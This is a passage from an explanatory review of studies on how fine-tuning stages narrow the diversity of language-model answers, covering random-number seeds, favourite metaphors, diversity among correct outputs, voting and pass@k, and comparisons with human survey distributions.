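Fortier and colleagues conclude from these figures that replies have already converged by the end of SFT. They also found that the same prompts produced the most uniform replies at every stage, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99 between successive stages. Their conclusion seems reasonable for Olmo but is weaker for Tülu, because similarities of 0.71 and 0.73 are about what Schaeffer and colleagues found between replies that express different ideas. The comparison also leaves out base models, which would have needed different prompts. It shows that much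 of the similarity was there before DPO, but not that SFT produced it.

### A base model has many answer distributions

The prompt given to the base model can determine which training stage appears to reduce diversity. Samanta and colleagues tested this with 15 requests for a random choice, such as a digit, a die roll or a prime number under 50. They supplied the first words of the reply in 100 styles, from "Yeet! The number is literally" to "According to my calculations, the number is", and collected 2,000 valid answers for each opening. They ran the test on four checkpoints each of OLMo 2 7B and Tülu 3 8B.

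The base models' answers depended heavily on the opening. With one opening a base model strongly favored 7, and with another it favored 1. After SFT the opening hardly mattered, and all 100 distributions were nearly the same. In most tasks, this shared distribution was close to one the base model had produced with one of the openings. Samanta and colleagues call that earlier distribution the seed, after the small crystal around which a liquid solidifies.

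DPO and RL then moved the answers away from the seed's exact distribution, mostly by making its most likely options even more likely. By the end of training, the combined probability of those options was 1.43 times its original level in OLMo 2 and 1.28 times in Tülu. In this account, SFT selects one of the base model's answer distributions, and the later stages sharpen it.

Much of the variety that SFT removed here was between prompts, so a researcher who uses a single base prompt can't see it. If that prompt happens to produce the seed, SFT will seem to have changed almost nothing, but with another prompt, SFT will seem to have replaced the favorite. This may be one reason why Ansari found a new favorite number in 12 of 15 fine-tuned models.

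But the method makes it fairly easy to find a seed. Samanta and colleagues chose the base distribution closest to the SFT results, and one of 100 varied distributions is likely to come close to any result that favors the usual numbers. Predicting the seed before SFT would be a much stronger test, which they propose as future work. They also found that a seed from OLMo 2's base model could match Tülu's SFT distribution, which suggests that the two families share preferences among numbers, but they again chose the seed by comparing it with the SFT results.

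The evidence is also limited to short lists of options. With numbers from 1 to 500, the later stages did not concentrate probability on the seed's main options. For colors and one-word metaphors about time, none of the 100 openings produced a recognizable seed, so Samanta and colleagues used the average SFT distribution instead. The later stages did concentrate probability on that distribution's likely answers, but this doesn't show whether those answers were already likely in the base model.

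### Teaching a model only the format

Published checkpoints show when a change happened, but developers usually change many things between one stage and the next. Repeating the training with altered data gives more direct evidence of the cause. Fortier and colleagues did this for SFT, starting from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers took 950 examples from LIMA, a small set of general instructions and replies that contains no requests for metaphors. They added 30 metaphors in the form "X is a Y", written with Claude's help. None of the 30 was about time, nostalgia, doubt, language or hope, and none used an image that the model might tend to use for those topics. They trained the model for 14 passes over the data, then asked it for 100 metaphors on each of the five topics.

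The model had clear favorite metaphors for at least four of the topics. It tended to describe time as a river, nostalgia as a photograph, doubt as a shadow and language as a map. Its metaphors for hope were more varied. When the training examples used a less common form ("Like Y, X is..."), the favorites were similar but less dominant. The SFT data had no examples for any of these topics, so it could not have supplied the favorites directly. This is good evidence that SFT can bring out preferences without teaching them.

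The favorites weren't always the ones that the base model showed when Fortier and colleagues prompted it like an assistant, however:

| Topic | Base model with assistant prompt | After format-only SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Time | river | river |
| Nostalgia | time machine | photograph |
| Doubt | shadow | shadow |
| Language | bridge | map |
| Hope | light | compass |

Three of the five changed. Fortier and colleagues suggest that a base model holds several potential favorites, which would explain this and also fits the random-number results. But if a favorite counts as already present whenever some prompt can elicit it, almost nothing could count as new. A fair test would fix a set of base prompts before training and check whether "photograph" is the most common answer to any of them.

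The source of the base model's own preferences is also unclear. In a preliminary analysis, Fortier and colleagues found that an image's frequency in the pretraining text was not enough to predict whether it would dominate.

### Adding one example

In a second set of experiments, Fortier and colleagues added a single metaphor for each of the five topics to the same training data. Each added example used the same request they later used to test the model, so the model could have scored perfectly by memorizing five replies. They trained four versions. In three, the added metaphors used the most common, second most common or sixth most common image from the format-only experiment. In the fourth, the metaphors used foods, with time as a sandwich and nostalgia as a cupcake.

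One example of the most common image raised that image to 48% to 92% of replies, depending on the topic. The sixth most common image reached only 1% to 12%, and the foods didn't appear at all. These results are the main basis for the paper's claim that SFT can't introduce a favorite.

They then varied the number of copies for the time metaphor. The model learned the river from one copy but needed five to seven for the sandwich. This contradicts the strongest version of their conclusion, because SFT did introduce the sandwich when there were more copies. They reply that even one copy is a lot, because assistants converge on many answers that never occur in their fine-tuning data.

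The river and the sandwich may differ only in degree. In a version of the experiment that trained all the model's weights, one example raised the river's probability from 57% to 90%, which multiplies its odds by about 6.8. If a sandwich starts with a probability of 0.01% and one copy multiplies its odds by the same factor, its probability rises to 0.07%, and a hundred samples would almost certainly contain no sandwiches. If every further copy has the same effect, five copies multiply the odds by about 14,500 and raise the sandwich's probability to 59%.

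This calculation is only an illustration. No food metaphors turned up in the samples before the example was added, but that means only that their probability was probably below about 3%. Real training also doesn't multiply the odds by a constant factor, and SFT tends to raise them more for unlikely replies. Still, the calculation shows that a sudden jump after several copies doesn't require two separate processes, one that reveals favorites and another that creates them. Each copy can raise the odds by a similar factor, and a rare answer needs more copies to become common.

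The model made 14 passes over the data, so it saw even a single added example 14 times. But seven copies made up less than 1% of the training set. If a developer trains on millions of replies from one or two other models, and those models keep giving the same answers, some of those answers could easily exceed that share. Fortier and colleagues didn't test such broad shifts in the data, and they ran the experiments on only one base model.

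Adding a food metaphor also made the model's favorite metaphors less common, which doesn't fit the idea of revealing or amplifying. When all the weights were trainable, the cupcake example reduced the photograph's share of nostalgia metaphors from 79% to 32%, although no cupcakes appeared in the answers. The sandwich example reduced the river's share from 57% to 39%. Some of this could be chance variation between training runs, but the average share of the favorites also fell, from 39% to 32%, in the main version, which trained only a small set of added weights. An unusual example may therefore make a model's answers more varied even if the model never repeats it.

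### How "serendipity" became a favorite

In the census, "serendipity" was the most common answer to "Pick a word". Parikh gave that prompt 200 times to each checkpoint of OLMo 3.1 32B. The base model never answered "serendipity" in 199 valid replies. After SFT it was the most common answer, with 27 of 198 (14%). Its share then fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after RL.

The base model's count of zero suggests that SFT introduced this favorite, but it isn't conclusive. A word with a true probability of 1.5% would still fail to appear in 199 replies about 5% of the time. Even from that starting point, reaching 14% means that the odds grew roughly tenfold. Parikh also sampled the base model as raw text, so many of its replies may not have been attempts to pick a word. "Serendipity" could have been a likely choice when the model did pick one.

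"Serendipity" may come from the SFT data, where it appears in 395 of the 2.15 million examples, or about one in 5,400. Some of those examples teach the model to use software tools, including one that returns a random word. That tool returned "serendipity" 21 times, more than any other word. A model trained on these examples could have learned to associate the word with a random choice.

The sandwich experiment required at least five examples in about 1,000, so by that standard 21 examples, or about one in 100,000, would be far too few. If the two cases are comparable, "serendipity" must have been a much more likely answer in the base model than the sandwich was. The other 374 examples may also have contributed, and a larger model may learn from fewer examples. The smaller OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B never gave the word in 50 attempts at any stage.

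The trace shows only a correlation, as Parikh acknowledges. Two further experiments could settle most of the question. The first would compare the base model's probability for "serendipity" with its probabilities for other words in a question-and-answer format. The second would repeat SFT without the 21 tool examples.

Samanta and colleagues describe DPO and RL as concentrating probability on the options that SFT had made likely, but here those stages made the top answer much rarer. The rule may hold on average and still fail for particular answers. Measuring entropy wouldn't reveal this, since the average entropy of the 32B model's answers kept falling while "serendipity" disappeared.

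### Closer fit to the training data

These experiments all track particular answers. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) examines how diversity changes as a model learns its fine-tuning data more thoroughly. The researchers had models write stories beginning "Once upon a time", and a second model labeled each story by eight attributes, including the main character's name, the location and the genre. The diversity score is the average entropy of these labels.

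Researchers first compared published base models with their fine-tuned versions, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters in the Qwen2.5 family and from 1 to 70 billion in Llama 3. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger fine-tuned models mostly wrote less varied ones. Asking for several stories at once raised the diversity score, but the fine-tuned models still scored lower than the base models.

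To find out why, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned models with different settings, training durations and amounts of data. They measured how much probability each model gave to fine-tuning replies it hadn't seen, which shows how closely it had learned to match that kind of reply. Models that matched these replies more closely had less diverse output. Training on more examples also lowered diversity. Their explanation is that the fine-tuning data covers a narrower range of content than the pretraining text, and that larger models fit this range more closely.

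These results are hard to explain if SFT only switches a model into the role of an assistant. A modest number of examples should be enough for that, and more of the same kind should make little difference. The continuing decline suggests that the model also learns the narrow range of content in the data. But more training could also keep amplifying answers that were already common in the base model's output, as in the river example. The average entropy of the labels can't separate these two effects, because it doesn't show which names and places became more common.

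Springer and colleagues also tested a way to keep the content varied while still learning from the same kind of replies:

1. During pretraining, each document begins with a short annotation that lists its topic, type and main entities. The model learns to write annotations as varied as the documents themselves.
2. During SFT, each example reply also comes with an annotation, but training ignores how well the model predicts it. The model learns how to write a reply that fits a given annotation, and nothing directly trains it to prefer the annotations in the fine-tuning data.
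3. When the model answers a request, it first writes an annotation and then a reply to match.

On the stories, a 2.5-billion-parameter model trained this way closed about 85% of the diversity gap between ordinary SFT and the base model. Diversity also rose with closer fit and with more examples, the opposite of the pattern under ordinary SFT. This result is stronger evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed what the model learned from the replies. It suggests that most of the diversity loss came from learning what the example replies were about, and that learning their style reduces diversity much less.

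The method needs annotations from the start of pretraining, so developers can't apply it to an existing base model. The 85% is a share of a score, as with the diversity that *Verbalized Sampling* recovered, so the recovered names and places may not be the ones the base model would have used.

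## Wrong answers removed or valid answers lost

How much a model's answers should vary depends on the request. It should answer 56 every time someone asks for 7 × 8, but if it tells every user the same bedtime story, they miss out on other stories. Before calling a diversity score too low, a researcher needs a standard for how much variety the request calls for. If the score fell during fine-tuning, the researcher also needs to know whether the lost replies were good.

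### Diversity among correct outputs

Correctness is the clearest standard because a program can check every reply on some tasks. Karouzos and colleagues used six such tasks to separate the diversity lost by removing wrong answers from the diversity lost among correct ones. They measured the average embedding distance first among all 16 replies to a prompt, then among only the correct replies, which requires at least two correct replies. If fine-tuning had only removed mistakes, only the first score would fall. A fall in the second score means the correct replies have become more alike.

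Here is the calculation for two invented samples of ten replies to "Name a fruit".

| | Apple | Mango | Carrot | Potato |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Fine-tuned model | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose diversity is the share of reply pairs that name different things. The base model's ten replies make 45 pairs, of which 37 differ, so its diversity is 0.82. Its six correct replies make 15 pairs, of which nine differ, so the diversity among them is 0.60. The fine-tuned model's ten replies are all correct, and 16 of their 45 pairs differ, so both of its scores are 0.36. Fine-tuning lowered diversity by 0.47 overall and by 0.24 among correct replies, so 52% of the loss remains after removing the mistakes.

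The table shows the shares that Karouzos and colleagues report. For comparison, the right-hand column gives the result of applying the calculation above to their published average scores for the base model and the final Instruct model.

| Task | A reply is correct if | Loss that remains, as reported | Loss that remains, from the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instruction following) | it obeys the format instructions | 83% | 91% |
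| Three mathematics tasks | its final answer is right | 57–64% | 60–70% |
| MBPP (programming) | the program passes the tests | 38% | 62% |
| HumanEval (programming) | the program passes the tests | under 10% | about 10% |

The two columns rank the tasks in the same order but differ on MBPP. Based on the averages, removed mistakes account for 38% of the loss there, so the two parts may have been swapped in the reported figure. A different way of averaging over problems could also explain the gap, and the paper gives no formula for the shares, so none of these percentages is precise. It still seems safe to conclude that removed mistakes account for most of the loss on HumanEval and little of it on IFEval.

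The method is weakest when a model gives few correct answers, as the base model does on HumanEval. One of the paper's tables puts its pass rate at 1.6% and another at 18%. Even at 18%, sixteen attempts contain about three correct programs on average, and many problems have fewer than two. The base model's score therefore comes mostly from the problems it solves most often, which may have only one obvious solution. That would make its correct programs look more alike than they would on typical problems, so the comparison would understate the narrowing. A fairer test would compare both models on the same problems, with the same number of correct replies from each.

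The meaning of the remaining loss depends on how the task defines a correct reply. Correct solutions to a mathematics problem all end in the same answer, so they can differ only in method and wording. A user who wants the answer loses nothing when the solutions become more alike. On IFEval, a reply can obey an instruction about format and still be poor in every other way, so some of the 83% may also be poor replies that fine-tuning removed.

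Karouzos and colleagues separately measured how much the programs' syntax trees differ from one another. Among correct MBPP programs, this score fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in Instruct and 0.59 in Think. On HumanEval, it stayed at 0.59 in Instruct and fell only to 0.53 in Think. The drop on MBPP is evidence of a real loss of alternative solutions on that benchmark, where the embedding figures are hardest to interpret.

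### Voting and repeated attempts

Variety can be useful even when only one answer is right. Majority voting over repeated samples helped the Olmo 3 base model far more than it helped Olmo 3 Think. Karouzos and colleagues attribute such gains to diversity among the correct outputs, because near-identical solutions add no independent evidence.

Voting counts only final answers, so correct solutions that use different methods all count as votes for the same answer. Suppose two models each get half of their attempts right. Model P solves half of the problems every time and gives the same wrong answer each time to each of the others. Model Q has a 50% chance of solving each problem, and its wrong answers are spread over many numbers. Voting doesn't help model P, but it raises model Q's accuracy from 50% to nearly 100%, because no single wrong number gets many votes. Model Q would gain just as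 much if all its correct solutions used the same method.

Voting depends on how the final answers to each problem vary, including the wrong ones. The diversity of correct outputs may predict the gain from voting only because models that vary their methods also vary their mistakes. A researcher who discards wrong answers before measuring diversity would miss the variety that makes voting work.

Voting can also make results worse. With 15 votes split between two possible answers, the right answer wins about 79% of the time if its probability is 0.6, but only 21% if it is 0.4. On TruthfulQA, whose questions cover common misconceptions, voting lowered the accuracy of every model Karouzos and colleagues tested. They attribute this to models converging confidently on the misconception. Fine-tuning can't be the whole cause, because voting lowered the base model's accuracy from 10.0% to 8.6%, about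 as much as it lowered Think's, from 8.6% to 6.9%.

Users who can check answers, for example by running a program against tests, need only one correct answer among many attempts. Pass@k measures how often at least one of k attempts is correct. Model P solves 50% of problems no matter how many attempts it makes. A model with a 20% chance of solving each problem on each attempt solves 20% of them in one attempt, but 59% in four and 97% in 16.

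Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, report such a crossover in real models. According to Karouzos and colleagues, Yue's team found that base models outperform models trained by RL with checkable rewards when both are allowed many attempts. If so, RL made the models more reliable on problems the base model could sometimes solve, but left them unable to solve some problems the base model would eventually have solved.

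Later results suggest that the crossover depends on the training. Zhu and colleagues found it when they trained only on rewards, but the model that they trained only on penalties still matched or beat its starting model at 256 attempts. The Olmo 3 results on MBPP are also mixed:

| Problems solved within | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23.9% | 45.0% | 50.9% | 54.0% |
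| Instruct, final | 37.8% | 48.9% | 51.7% | 53.2% |
| Think, final | 44.1% | 53.7% | 56.1% | 58.0% |

The base model catches up with Instruct by 16 attempts, but not with Think. Its lead over Instruct is 0.8 percentage points on 500 problems, which could easily be chance. Both fine-tuned models also went through SFT and DPO, so this is not a test of RL alone. Sixteen attempts may be too few for a crossover to appear, but very large numbers of attempts make lucky guesses likely. If a model has a 1% chance of guessing a numerical answer, 256 attempts will include the right one 92% of the time, even if the model can't solve the problem.

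### Poor replies and combined replies

Most requests have no answer key, so researchers have to judge the quality of replies. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that much of the apparent loss of diversity is harmless. In their account, a fine-tuned model drops poor content and combines in one reply several views that a base model would spread over many. A model shows distributional pluralism when it gives different views in different replies, in proportion to how common each view is, and Overton pluralism when every reply sets out the range of reasonable views.

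Suppose ten people ask which fruit to buy. A base model recommends an apple to six, a mango to three and a fig to one. A fine-tuned model sends all ten the same paragraph comparing apples, mangoes and figs. Its replies have no diversity, yet each person hears about three fruits instead of one. A researcher could detect this by listing the valid points in a pool of base-model replies and counting how many appear in a single fine-tuned reply.

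This explanation works only where a reply can include several views. A one-word answer can't name both oak and maple, and a story usually has one plot. Even for metaphors about time, most replies contained only one metaphor, usually a river.

The explanation is more plausible for contested questions, but the evidence there is hard to interpret. Karouzos and colleagues used a classifier to estimate how often pairs of replies to the PRISM questions entail or contradict each other. On their scale, 0 means the replies entail one another, 1 means they are neutral, and anything above 1 means contradictions outweigh agreement. The base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. They interpret Instruct's score as a narrowing of its positions. But the score would also fall in the case Lake and colleagues describe, because replies that all contain the same balanced summary would entail one another.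 A high score isn't necessarily good either, because the contradictions in Think's replies could reflect several points of view or inconsistency.

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers diversity together with quality. According to Karouzos and colleagues' summary, it found that models trained on preferences retain more diversity among high-quality outputs. This seems to conflict with the narrowing among correct outputs described above, but the two findings may be about different quantities.

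Suppose a base model writes ten replies, of which three are good, each with a different idea. A fine-tuned model writes ten good replies that cover five ideas, two replies for each. The fine-tuned model produces more good ideas, but 11% of the pairs of its good replies repeat an idea, while none of the base model's do. For someone who reads ten replies and picks one, the number of ideas matters more than the repetition. Someone who can generate thousands of replies and easily discard the bad ones may prefer the base model.

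### Less randomness, more meaning

A base model's variety may also include a lot of randomness that doesn't change a reply's meaning. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, tested this on base and fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They drew 100 replies to each of 100 prompts in mathematics, programming, sentence completion and stories. For each prompt, they measured the entropy per token and the average embedding distance between replies.

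Fine-tuning lowered the entropy per token in every comparison, as expected from the branching factor. The total entropy of a reply, which also counts uncertainty about where the reply will stop, usually fell too. But on stories it rose by 29% in Gemma and was almost unchanged in Qwen. The fine-tuned versions of both models wrote longer stories, and the extra length can offset or outweigh the drop in entropy per token.

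Cheng and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that predicts embedding distance from entropy per token, controlling for length and task. A one-standard-deviation increase in entropy raised the predicted distance by 0.69 on the log-odds scale for base models and by 2.01 for fine-tuned ones. The randomness that remains after fine-tuning is therefore more closely tied to differences in meaning. This fits the idea that fine-tuning removes a lot of noise, such as base models' tendency to treat a story prompt as a short text to complete.

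But the same statistical model contains evidence of narrowing. At average entropy and equal length, it predicts a lower embedding distance for fine-tuned models, by 0.33 on the log-odds scale. Ignoring length effects, the steeper slope would offset this only at entropies about a quarter of a standard deviation above average, and nearly all the fine-tuned models' averages are lower than that. The model therefore predicts that fine-tuned replies will usually be more alike. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their entropy measures don't capture factual accuracy or human preferences, so their results can't show whether the lost meanings were worth keeping.

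### Evidence that valid answers were lost

Better quality doesn't rule out a loss of valid answers. On WritingPrompts, a language model judge preferred the final Think and Instruct stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. Karouzos and colleagues report that the Vendi score of 16 stories fell from 6.9 to 2.6. The judge compared one pair of stories at a time, so it couldn't penalize a model for writing nearly the same story for everyone. Incoherent stories surely account for some of the base model's 6.9. Measuring how much would require comparing the diversity of the fine-tuned stories with that of base-model stories of equal quality.

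When a prompt asks for a random digit, all ten digits are equally good, but fine-tuned models choose 7 far more often than their base models do. In Parikh's comparison over fixed lists of common answers, SFT on the larger OLMo model also raised the share of the model's most frequent answer, mostly at the expense of other valid answers. Removing mistakes can't explain either change, so fine-tuning can reduce valid alternatives as well as wrong ones, at least for one-word answers.

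Knowing that valid alternatives have become rarer isn't enough to decide how common they should be. If most people asked to name a tree would say oak, a model that often says oak may be doing what its users expect.

### The spread of human answers

Parikh compared the census with the older survey of American undergraduates. In the 20 shared categories, the most common answer made up an average of 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first responses. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20. The students also had more answers with a share above 5%, at 4.8 per category compared with the models' 2.8. Tomato, for example, made up 11% of the students' first vegetables but 0.2% of the models'. That gap may be justified, since a tomato is botanically a fruit.

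Parikh warns that this is not a matched experiment, and several differences could affect the gap:

- The students listed as many examples as they could, and the comparison uses only the first. The models gave a single word.
- Each student contributed one list, but most models answered each prompt eight times.
- The wording differed in six categories, so Parikh reran those with the survey's wording on an earlier panel of 44 models. Wording can matter a great deal: diamond made up 30% of answers to "gemstone" and 88% to "a precious stone".
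- The shared categories tend to have an obvious favorite. The models' average of 69% there compares with a median of 58% over all 96 categories.
- The students were a narrow group, surveyed around 2004. A broader population would probably give more varied answers.

To account for the repeated answers, Parikh also gave each model one vote, for its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with a complete human distribution. The top answer then took 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the students'. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the students. Repeated sampling can't explain a gap this large, although the other differences remain. Of the models' votes, 92% went to answers that at least one student had given, so models mostly choose from the same answers as people but favor far fewer of them.

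The human figures also aren't always a good target. When asked to name a country, 66% of the students named the United States, where they lived. The models named it twice in 820 answers and spread the rest over Japan, France, Canada and others. A model that copied the students' distribution would give less varied answers here, and there is no obvious reason for it to name the country where those students lived.

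### Too narrow and too varied

A survey offers a better target when the task is to imitate the people who took it. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) calculated the probability that two independent answers to the same question match, which is the sum of squared probabilities used in the order-2 effective number. For each question, they divided the model's value by the human one. A ratio of 1 means that the model's answers are as varied as people's, and a ratio of 2 means that the model has half as many effective answers as people do. A ratio below 1 means that the model's answers are more varied.

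The questions came from three large opinion surveys, one of which covers many countries. Each prompt described a demographic group, gave a question and its options, and asked for one answer. The four models had 2 to 4 billion parameters, and their developers had already fine-tuned them as assistants. Before further training, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while the median for the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was much closer to 1.

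Skobelev and colleagues then trained the models on real survey answers. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four had median ratios within 10% of 1 on all three surveys. Fewer examples sometimes made the match worse. On the American General Social Survey, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio rose to 2.22 before falling.

Their theory explains how training on too little data can push a model in either direction. Suppose a population splits evenly between yes and no, so that two people give the same answer 50% of the time. A model that learns from a small sample might say yes 60% of the time after one training run and 40% after another. The two runs average to the correct 50%, but within each run two of the model's answers match 52% of the time, so random errors like these make a model too narrow.

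Systematic errors can instead make a model's answers too varied. If a population splits 80 to 20 between two answers, two randomly chosen people agree 68% of the time. If a model starts from an even split and has only reached 70 to 30, two of its answers match 58% of the time. With a different starting point, incomplete learning could leave the model's answers too narrow.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the human and model probabilities of a match can't differ by more than the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. At a divergence of 0.01, for example, they differ by at most 0.1. A model close to the human distribution must therefore have nearly the right spread, but a model can have the right spread and still give too much probability to the wrong answers. If 70% of people say yes and a model outputs no 70% of the time, the model's ratio is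 still exactly 1.

In another experiment, they compared the syntax trees of the models' Python programs with those of accepted human submissions to programming problems from a collection called CodeNet. Before training, the two Gemma models' programs were less varied than people's and the two Qwen models' were more varied, with median ratios of model to human variety from 0.74 to 1.64. After training on the full set of human programs, all four models' ratios moved closer to 1.

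Some of the Qwen models' extra variety may have come from programs that gave wrong results, because the models' programs only had to be valid Python to count, while the human programs all worked. Comparing only the programs that pass the tests would show how much of it did.

The experiments also depend on having a sample of the answers the model should imitate. Researchers can use thousands of survey answers to teach a model how opinions vary in a country, but it is much less clear whose answers it should imitate when someone asks for advice or a story. On factual questions, a model should not reproduce people's mistakes as often as people make them.
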